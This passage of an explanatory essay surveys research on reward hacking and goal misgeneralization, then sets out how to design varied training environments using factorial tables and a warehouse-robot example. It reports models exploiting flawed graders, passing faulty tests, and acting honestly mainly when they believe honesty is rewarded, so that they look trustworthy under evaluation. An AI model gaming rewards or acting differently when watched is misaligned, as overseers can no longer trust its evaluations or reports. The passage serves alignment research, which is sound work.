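So variety in flawed graders did not reliably produce a strong reward-seeker, contrary to the simplest version of the selection argument. The models may not have trained for long enough, or the tasks may have been too similar, since nearly all of them involved software. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from four environments with different loopholes. The exploits transferred only "in structured but limited ways", but in several cases those learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those copied from another model's outputs. Ordinary task performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who tracked only that performance could miss the problem.

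### Training on beneficial behaviour

Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) built synthetic conversations around 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains including health, law and engineering. In one, a user planning an article asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier exists, and the scoring criteria reward a clear retraction with no invented sources.

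The OpenAI researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement-learning mixture with these conversations, and compared the result with a model trained for the same amount on the standard mixture alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. On 53 other evaluations, covering topics such as deception, reward hacking and mental health, the model did better on 44, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

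The gains didn't depend on varied subjects. In another experiment, the replaced 5% consisted only of conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of reward hacking in code. When the researchers left out all conversations about health and science, the model still improved on health evaluations. The invariance theorems don't predict this, because they assume a learner starts without any associations between features. A language model apparently already associates honesty about medicine with honesty about code, so training one also changes the other.

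These results make it less likely that reinforcement learning inevitably turns a model against its developers' intentions. But they don't establish whether the model learned to be honest or learned that graders reward honesty. The scoring criteria rewarded honest answers, so either lesson would have earned the same reward. The independent evaluations don't settle this either, because a reward-seeking model could score well by recognizing what they test. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have looked trustworthy if tested only under that belief. Measuring the grader gap before and after training on beneficial traits would help show which lesson the model learned.

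The model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. Prompts asking for a harmful persona damaged its health advice less than the other model's. The researchers then trained a model on inaccurate medical advice, with and without earlier training on beneficial behaviour. The version with the earlier training did far better on evaluations outside health. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that the comparison model in this experiment had no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may come partly from ordinary training.

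### What the model knows before training starts

Unlike a maze agent, a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing. To predict that writing, it has to learn early on what people mean by "helpfulness" or "honesty". *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that because these concepts are there from the beginning, they are more likely to shape the model's motivations, although it could understand them without being motivated by them.

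Mallen and Shlegeris accept that the intended motivation may have this advantage, particularly if developers describe it to the model in detail. They add that many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because the models never tried them. Li and colleagues' experiment with cheese preferences also showed that explaining a value to a model beforehand can determine which value it learns from ambiguous examples.

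Instructions can help in another way when the grader is known to be flawed. In "inoculation prompting", developers change their training instructions to match what the grader rewards. The warehouse developer would tell the robot to stand on the plate while that earns reward, and to fetch the parcel later. A robot motivated to follow instructions then loses no reward in training, so training is less likely to replace that motivation. According to Højmark and colleagues, this can partly reduce the harm but can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

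Some apparent reward-seekers may have the right goal but a false belief about what their developers want. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model that refuses to satisfy a faulty test and loses reward for it. Training might make the model care about passing faulty tests, or it might convince the model that its developers wanted the test passed. Redwood Research suggests that a model with this false belief might behave better if someone persuaded it that the user didn't want what was rewarded. Evidence about the user's wishes would not change the behavior of a model that cares only about reward.

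Pretraining gives a model the concepts of both a grader and honesty, so pretraining doesn't favour only the intended goal. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as models learn more about their own situation and developers use more reinforcement learning. They tested the gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI released, which had already been through its usual training, and found an average gap of 33 points in the grader's favour before anyone had trained it to exploit tests.

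## Can developers design variation that meets the assumptions?

Moving parcels around can separate the task from the dock, the light and anything else in the warehouse that the designer controls, but not from the approval of a grader that is always right. The designer can check this separation before training by making a table of how each environment sets each factor. Statisticians use the same kind of table to plan experiments in which several causes might explain one result.

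### Checking a set of environments

The check has four steps.

1. List everything that might serve as a proxy for the goal, along with anything that might reveal when a proxy works, such as the floor colour.
2. Make a table with one row per environment and one column per factor, and fill in the settings.
3. Look for columns that never change and for columns that follow from the others.
4. Add environments that break these patterns, and confirm that the reward favours the intended goal in each.

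Two causes are aliased if a design always changes them together, so that its results can't show which one matters. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives the example of four runs of a chemical process, two at 250 degrees with 1.0% catalyst and two at 200 degrees with 1.5%. If the yield differs between the two settings, the cause could be the temperature, the catalyst, or both, and repeating the same settings can't show which.

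Language-model training can have the same faults. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes how to create them on purpose. In one kind of dataset, the correct answers contain an irrelevant detail, such as a date, that the wrong answers lack, which amounts to a tied column. In another, the correct answers to mathematics problems all lie between 1 and 5, which amounts to a fixed column. A table for the 526 practice apps would also have a fixed column, because the user is logged in to every app. Developers don't routinely look for these faults. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for checking that an environment works correctly are well established, but methods for evaluating diversity remain under-researched.

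### Four factors in the warehouse

Suppose the designer lists four yes-or-no factors: whether the parcel lies at the dock, whether the light shines on the parcel, whether the camera has a tint, and whether the floor is slippery. Each environment fixes all four factors. Within it, the designer can generate any number of levels from random seeds, which determine the shelves and the robot's starting point.

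To find ties, the designer scores yes as +1 and no as −1, subtracts each column's average, and calculates the rank of the table, which is the number of columns that carry independent information. With four factors, the highest possible rank is 4, and reaching it takes at least five environments. This is the affine independence that the theorems require of the spurious means, applied to the designer's settings. (It carries over to the means only if each factor shifts a feature of its own.)

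If the parcel lies at the dock in every environment, the dock column is all zeros after the subtraction, and the rank is at most 3. If the light shines on the parcel exactly when the parcel is at the dock, the light column repeats the dock column, and the rank is again at most 3. The designer can combine the remaining factors in all eight ways and run a million seeds of each, but new seeds only add copies of rows already in the table.

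Five warehouses are enough to reach rank 4 if each new one changes a single factor.

| Warehouse | Parcel at dock | Light on parcel | Tinted camera | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | yes |

This satisfies the linear condition, but a robot that checks the dock and then the light will find the parcel in all five warehouses. The designer could instead keep each change when making the next one, so that the parcel is off the dock from the second warehouse onwards and unlit from the third. That also gives rank 4 with five warehouses, and the robot has to find unlit parcels on shelves. But no warehouse has an unlit parcel at the dock, so the robot can learn never to look at the dock when it is dark.

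A full factorial design includes every combination of settings, so four factors require sixteen warehouses. A fractional factorial design uses a chosen subset of those combinations. Rocke describes a half-fraction for four factors in eight runs, in which the fourth factor's score equals the product of the other three. In the warehouse example, these are the eight combinations with an even number of yeses. Every pair of factors then appears in all four yes/no combinations, and the rank is 4.

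The half-fraction also has a better margin than the five warehouses in the table. For example, the combination "dock plus light minus tint minus slipperiness" equals 4 in warehouse 1 and 2 in the others, so its variance is only 0.64. In the half-fraction its variance is 4, which makes its variation much easier to detect in a limited sample.

A non-linear learner can still exploit the half-fraction, because the product of any three factors gives the fourth. For example, in the warehouses with a clear camera and a dry floor, the parcel is either lit and at the dock or unlit and on a shelf. A robot could learn to ignore lit shelves under these conditions. This would save time in training, but the robot would miss the parcel in one of the eight warehouses that the designer left out, where the camera is clear, the floor is dry and the parcel is on a lit shelf.

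| Design | Warehouses | Rank | A shortcut that still finds every parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel always at the dock | 8 | 3 | go to the dock |
| Light on the parcel only at the dock | 8 | 3 | ignore lit shelves |
| One change at a time | 5 | 4 | check only the dock and the light |
| Changes that accumulate | 5 | 4 | ignore an unlit dock |
| Half-fraction | 8 | 4 | ignore lit shelves if the camera is clear and the floor dry |
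| Full crossing | 16 | 4 | none that uses only these factors |

Rocke explains that experimenters accept fractional designs because interactions among many factors are often small when the response is smooth. A neural network's policy need not be as smooth as a chemical yield may be. Rocke also points out that if any one of the four factors has no effect, the half-fraction becomes a full crossing of the other three. So if friction makes no difference to how the robot searches, the eight warehouses are enough.

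In simulation, there is little reason to build eight fewer warehouses. But even with the full crossing, ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right goal. With equal shares, each combination makes up about 6% of the levels, and in two of the three mazes tested earlier, the proxy had to be separated from the goal in about 10% of levels. A shortcut that fails in only one combination might therefore survive unless the designer gives that combination more weight or uses regret-based selection. The warehouses that separate the proxy from the goal should also be included from the start of training, since Brown and Young found that preferences from early training persist.

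### Bridges between datasets

Robot policies can learn shortcuts when nobody checks their training data for tied columns. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Each laboratory filmed its own tasks in its own surroundings, so the scene usually identifies the task. When the researchers told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different laboratory's data.

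They then reproduced the problem with a real robot arm. They trained the robot model π0 on one object filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. With the viewpoints swapped, it succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised this to 75% and stopped the model from using the viewpoint, rather than the instruction, to decide what to do. Artificially generating the missing viewpoints helped less, with a success rate of 55%.

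The third object helped so much because it raised the rank, even though the researchers never filmed the original objects from the swapped viewpoints. The original two combinations had a rank of 1, and three objects and two viewpoints require a rank of 3. Adding the third object brought the total to four of the six possible combinations, which is just enough for rank 3. Xing and colleagues call such data a "bridge".

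More variety can also make generalization worse. In a simulated version, the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten, but each task had its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero for MiniVLA, a small model that follows language instructions. Because each viewpoint identified a single task, the model didn't need to read the instruction during training.

Rank is a yes-or-no test of linear ties, but Xing and colleagues also give a graded measure. For two batches of data that have no viewpoint or task in common, the normalized mutual information between viewpoint and task is 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* is the total entropy of the viewpoints and tasks within both batches, in bits. If each batch has one viewpoint and one task, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1, a perfect tie. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, *C* is 8 and the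 measure falls to 1/3. The tie weakens as each batch becomes more varied, but it disappears only if the batches overlap.

### When the list is long

Twenty yes-or-no factors have more than a million combinations. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a proposal for robot learning, also counts what is needed to cover only pairs of settings. Twenty factors form 190 pairs with four combinations each, or 760 combinations. Each environment covers 190 of these at once, so far fewer than 760 environments are needed. If a designer sets every factor in every environment by a separate coin toss, 40 environments will contain all 760 combinations with a probability above 99%, and will almost certainly have full rank. Just over 100 environments would be enough to cover every combination of three factors as well.

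So in simulation, keeping the coin tosses separate matters more than the number of environments. If one toss sets both the dock and the light, the two vary together across all 40 environments.

With a real robot, someone has to move or repaint the table for each change. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared ways of combining such factors with little manual work. One design, called L, changes one factor at a time from a fixed starting point, and another, called Stair, keeps each change when making the next. These are the two five-warehouse designs above. On a real robot, a policy trained on data from such a strategy succeeded in 59 of 90 tests with unseen combinations, compared with 22 for a policy trained on the same amount of data without deliberate variation. Most of the benefit depended on an existing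 robot dataset, without which the policy succeeded in 28 tests.

Their Diagonal design changes every factor at once, each time to settings it hasn't used before. With two settings per factor, it has only two environments, so every factor is aliased with every other. Diagonal still generally did better than random combinations in simulation, probably because the factors were things like table texture and camera position, and the robot was given its goal directly. Aliasing two nuisance factors does no harm if neither can serve as a proxy or reveal when a proxy works. A designer can therefore save effort on the camera tint and the friction, but should be more careful with the dock and the light.

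*Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) proposes another way to save effort, in which the developer estimates how quickly performance improves with more data on each factor and allocates the budget accordingly. This works only if the evaluation already includes the situations that matter. If every test warehouse has its parcel at the dock, data with parcels on shelves will appear useless.

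### Proxies missing from the table

Moving the parcel breaks every proxy that stays at the dock, including ones nobody listed, such as the worn patch of floor, but not proxies that travel with the parcel. If every parcel carries a barcode, "fetch the barcode" earns full reward in all sixteen warehouses, and the designer won't notice unless somebody thinks to add a barcode column.

Developers can look for unlisted proxies by hiding the information that defines the task and measuring how well a learner does without it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) does this with a test of how well a model judges the relation between two sentences. A small model reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences and 61.6% with only one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Developers of practice apps could similarly train an agent without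 the user's request. If it orders the right burger more often than chance, something about the menu reveals the answer. The test shows that a proxy exists but doesn't identify it. It can also miss a proxy that is hidden along with the task information. For example, a designer who erases the parcel from the robot's images will probably erase the barcode too.

Other methods try to identify the proxy. *UNMASK* (2026) searches a text dataset for attributes that change the probability of a label, then tests whether a trained classifier relies on them. But the right clue also changes that probability, so someone still has to decide which clues are legitimate. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this decision by assuming that a spurious link is one that a pretrained model would not predict. That may work for a strange persona that appears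 in the training examples. It seems less promising for the dock, because parcels and loading docks often appear together in ordinary text.

Looking inside the network isn't yet a reliable alternative. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features, show promise when the spurious features are simple but often fail on data unlike the training data.

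### Combinations nobody can build, and rewards nobody is sure of

Some cells of the table stay empty because the designer can't build the combinations they represent. If a lamp lights whatever lies at the dock, a parcel there can't be unlit. This correlation is harmless as long as it holds wherever the robot works, but the lamp may fail one day. Similarly, a developer can't safely give an untested language-model agent real, unsupervised control of a company's bank account, so every training environment has "no" in the column "these consequences are real". If an agent can tell whether the consequences are real, no amount of variation in training will show how it behaves when they are.

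In other cases, the designer can build the environment but isn't sure what to reward. For example, the designer may not know whether the robot should still fetch a parcel that a worker is holding or one that has burst open. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee doesn't settle such cases, because it assumes the reward is right. Adding a row to the table doesn't help until somebody decides what the robot should do in that case.

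A robot that learns a reward from human demonstrations could ask for the demonstrations it needs. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) designed a method for this in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. When a person carries a coffee cup past a laptop at varying distances, the robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person wasn't paying attention to it. The method compares how much each feature varies across demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where the robot does or doesn't optimize it. The robot then says which features it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, the method recovered the intended reward better than random questions did.

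Merker and colleagues' method needs a list of candidate features, which a language model helps to narrow down. It also treats high variation in a feature as the reason for the robot to ask about it. In the warehouse, every demonstration would end at the dock, so the distance to the dock would hardly vary and the robot would have little reason to ask about it. The method is therefore better suited to features that people neglect than to proxies that always occur with the goal.

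### Choosing among several hypotheses

Hypothesis diversification needs less foresight. It trains several models that all fit the training data but disagree on new data, and somebody then chooses among them. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to the game where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training.

Their agent explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared the agent's observations with the rewarded and unrewarded moments from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person looked at a typical image for each and picked the coin reward. After further training on that reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for a policy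 that always moved right.

This was a real improvement from a single bit of human feedback, though the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues tested it on only one game. The designers still had to supply levels in which the coin and the wall were apart. They didn't have to provide rewards for those levels, which is useful when rewards are hard to provide, but the method would have had no data to distinguish the coin from the wall if every new level had kept the coin at the end.

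*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found a similar dependence in image classification. Changing only the unlabelled data could make the best network architecture do no better than chance. Many pairs of hypotheses also disagreed with each other even though both failed to generalize. For example, dock-seeking and light-seeking disagree whenever the light is away from the dock, but a person choosing between them can't choose parcel-seeking. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removed the need for a separate unlabelled dataset, which makes hypotheses easier to generate, but a person still needs a case where they differ to choose between them.

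More recent work has kept several hypotheses open for longer. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that adapt to unlabelled test images by becoming more confident. Five runs of an existing method ended up almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 33% to 45%. The researchers therefore adapted several copies at once, pushed them to differ from one another and combined their predictions, which improved accuracy by about one to four percentage points.

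Combining predictions makes more sense for image labels than for goals. Armstrong and colleagues tried something similar with an agent that maximized the average of the two rewards, and it collected the coin in 65.4% of levels. An agent in that game can get the coin and then run to the end, but a robot with time for only one trip has to choose between the dock and the parcel. Averaging the two goals doesn't determine which one the developer wants.

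### Using a language model to spot the proxy

A language model can do some of the thinking that the table requires. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the maze in which the cheese lies in or near the upper right corner. Two thirds of the way through training, they showed GPT-4 samples of the mouse's paths and asked how the mouse might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. (Langosco and colleagues had already published the example, so GPT-4 may have known about it.)

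The researchers then let the mouse run in mazes with the cheese anywhere and asked GPT-4 to choose between two paths, for about 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to finish training the mouse in the original mazes. GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes, but 77% of the time it correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing.

The new reward improved generalization for most sizes of the region where the cheese could appear, particularly size 4. It didn't help at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, so even a perfect judge would have scored both goals the same. The researchers assumed that the developer couldn't change the training mazes. A developer who can change them should follow GPT-4's advice and move the cheese.

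This suggests that a language model is more useful for proposing factors to vary than for judging behaviour in environments where the factors vary together. GPT-4's suggestions included moving walls, different starting points and fake cheeses, as well as moving the cheese. Most of these would be easy to try, and a longer list adds little work if a coin toss sets each factor. But a language model's list will also have gaps, and they may be the same as the designer's.

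### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A robot in an unfamiliar warehouse could hand control to a person. Early work in 2024 let agents ask an expert for help in exchange for a penalty, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this as a complement to their method. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger test. An agent masters its training tasks without any contact with an expert, then faces unfamiliar tasks in which it can hand control to one and take it back.

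In a comparison of 23 methods across 19 environments, no method was the best in more than three, and asking for help at random moments often did as well as more sophisticated strategies. A strategy trained directly on the test tasks, which isn't possible in practice, did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. So there is plenty of room for improvement, and a developer can't yet count on an agent to know when it needs help.

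Goal misgeneralization is probably harder to detect than the cases in this test. The unfamiliar tasks included larger mazes and more difficult CoinRun levels, where the agent may lack the skill to succeed. A robot that drives to an empty dock, by contrast, has the skills it needs. It may be as sure of its next move as it was in training, and the dock may look the same as it did then. Danesh and colleagues also found that strategies that used raw observations usually did better than those that used only the agent's internal signals. They suggest that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't develop a useful sense of its own uncertainty.

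An agent that kept both "go to the dock" and "fetch the parcel" as possible goals would have a clearer reason to ask, because the two goals require different actions once the dock is empty. The methods Danesh and colleagues compared would not detect this difference, because they base the decision to ask on the agent's confidence in its next action or on how unusual the scene is.
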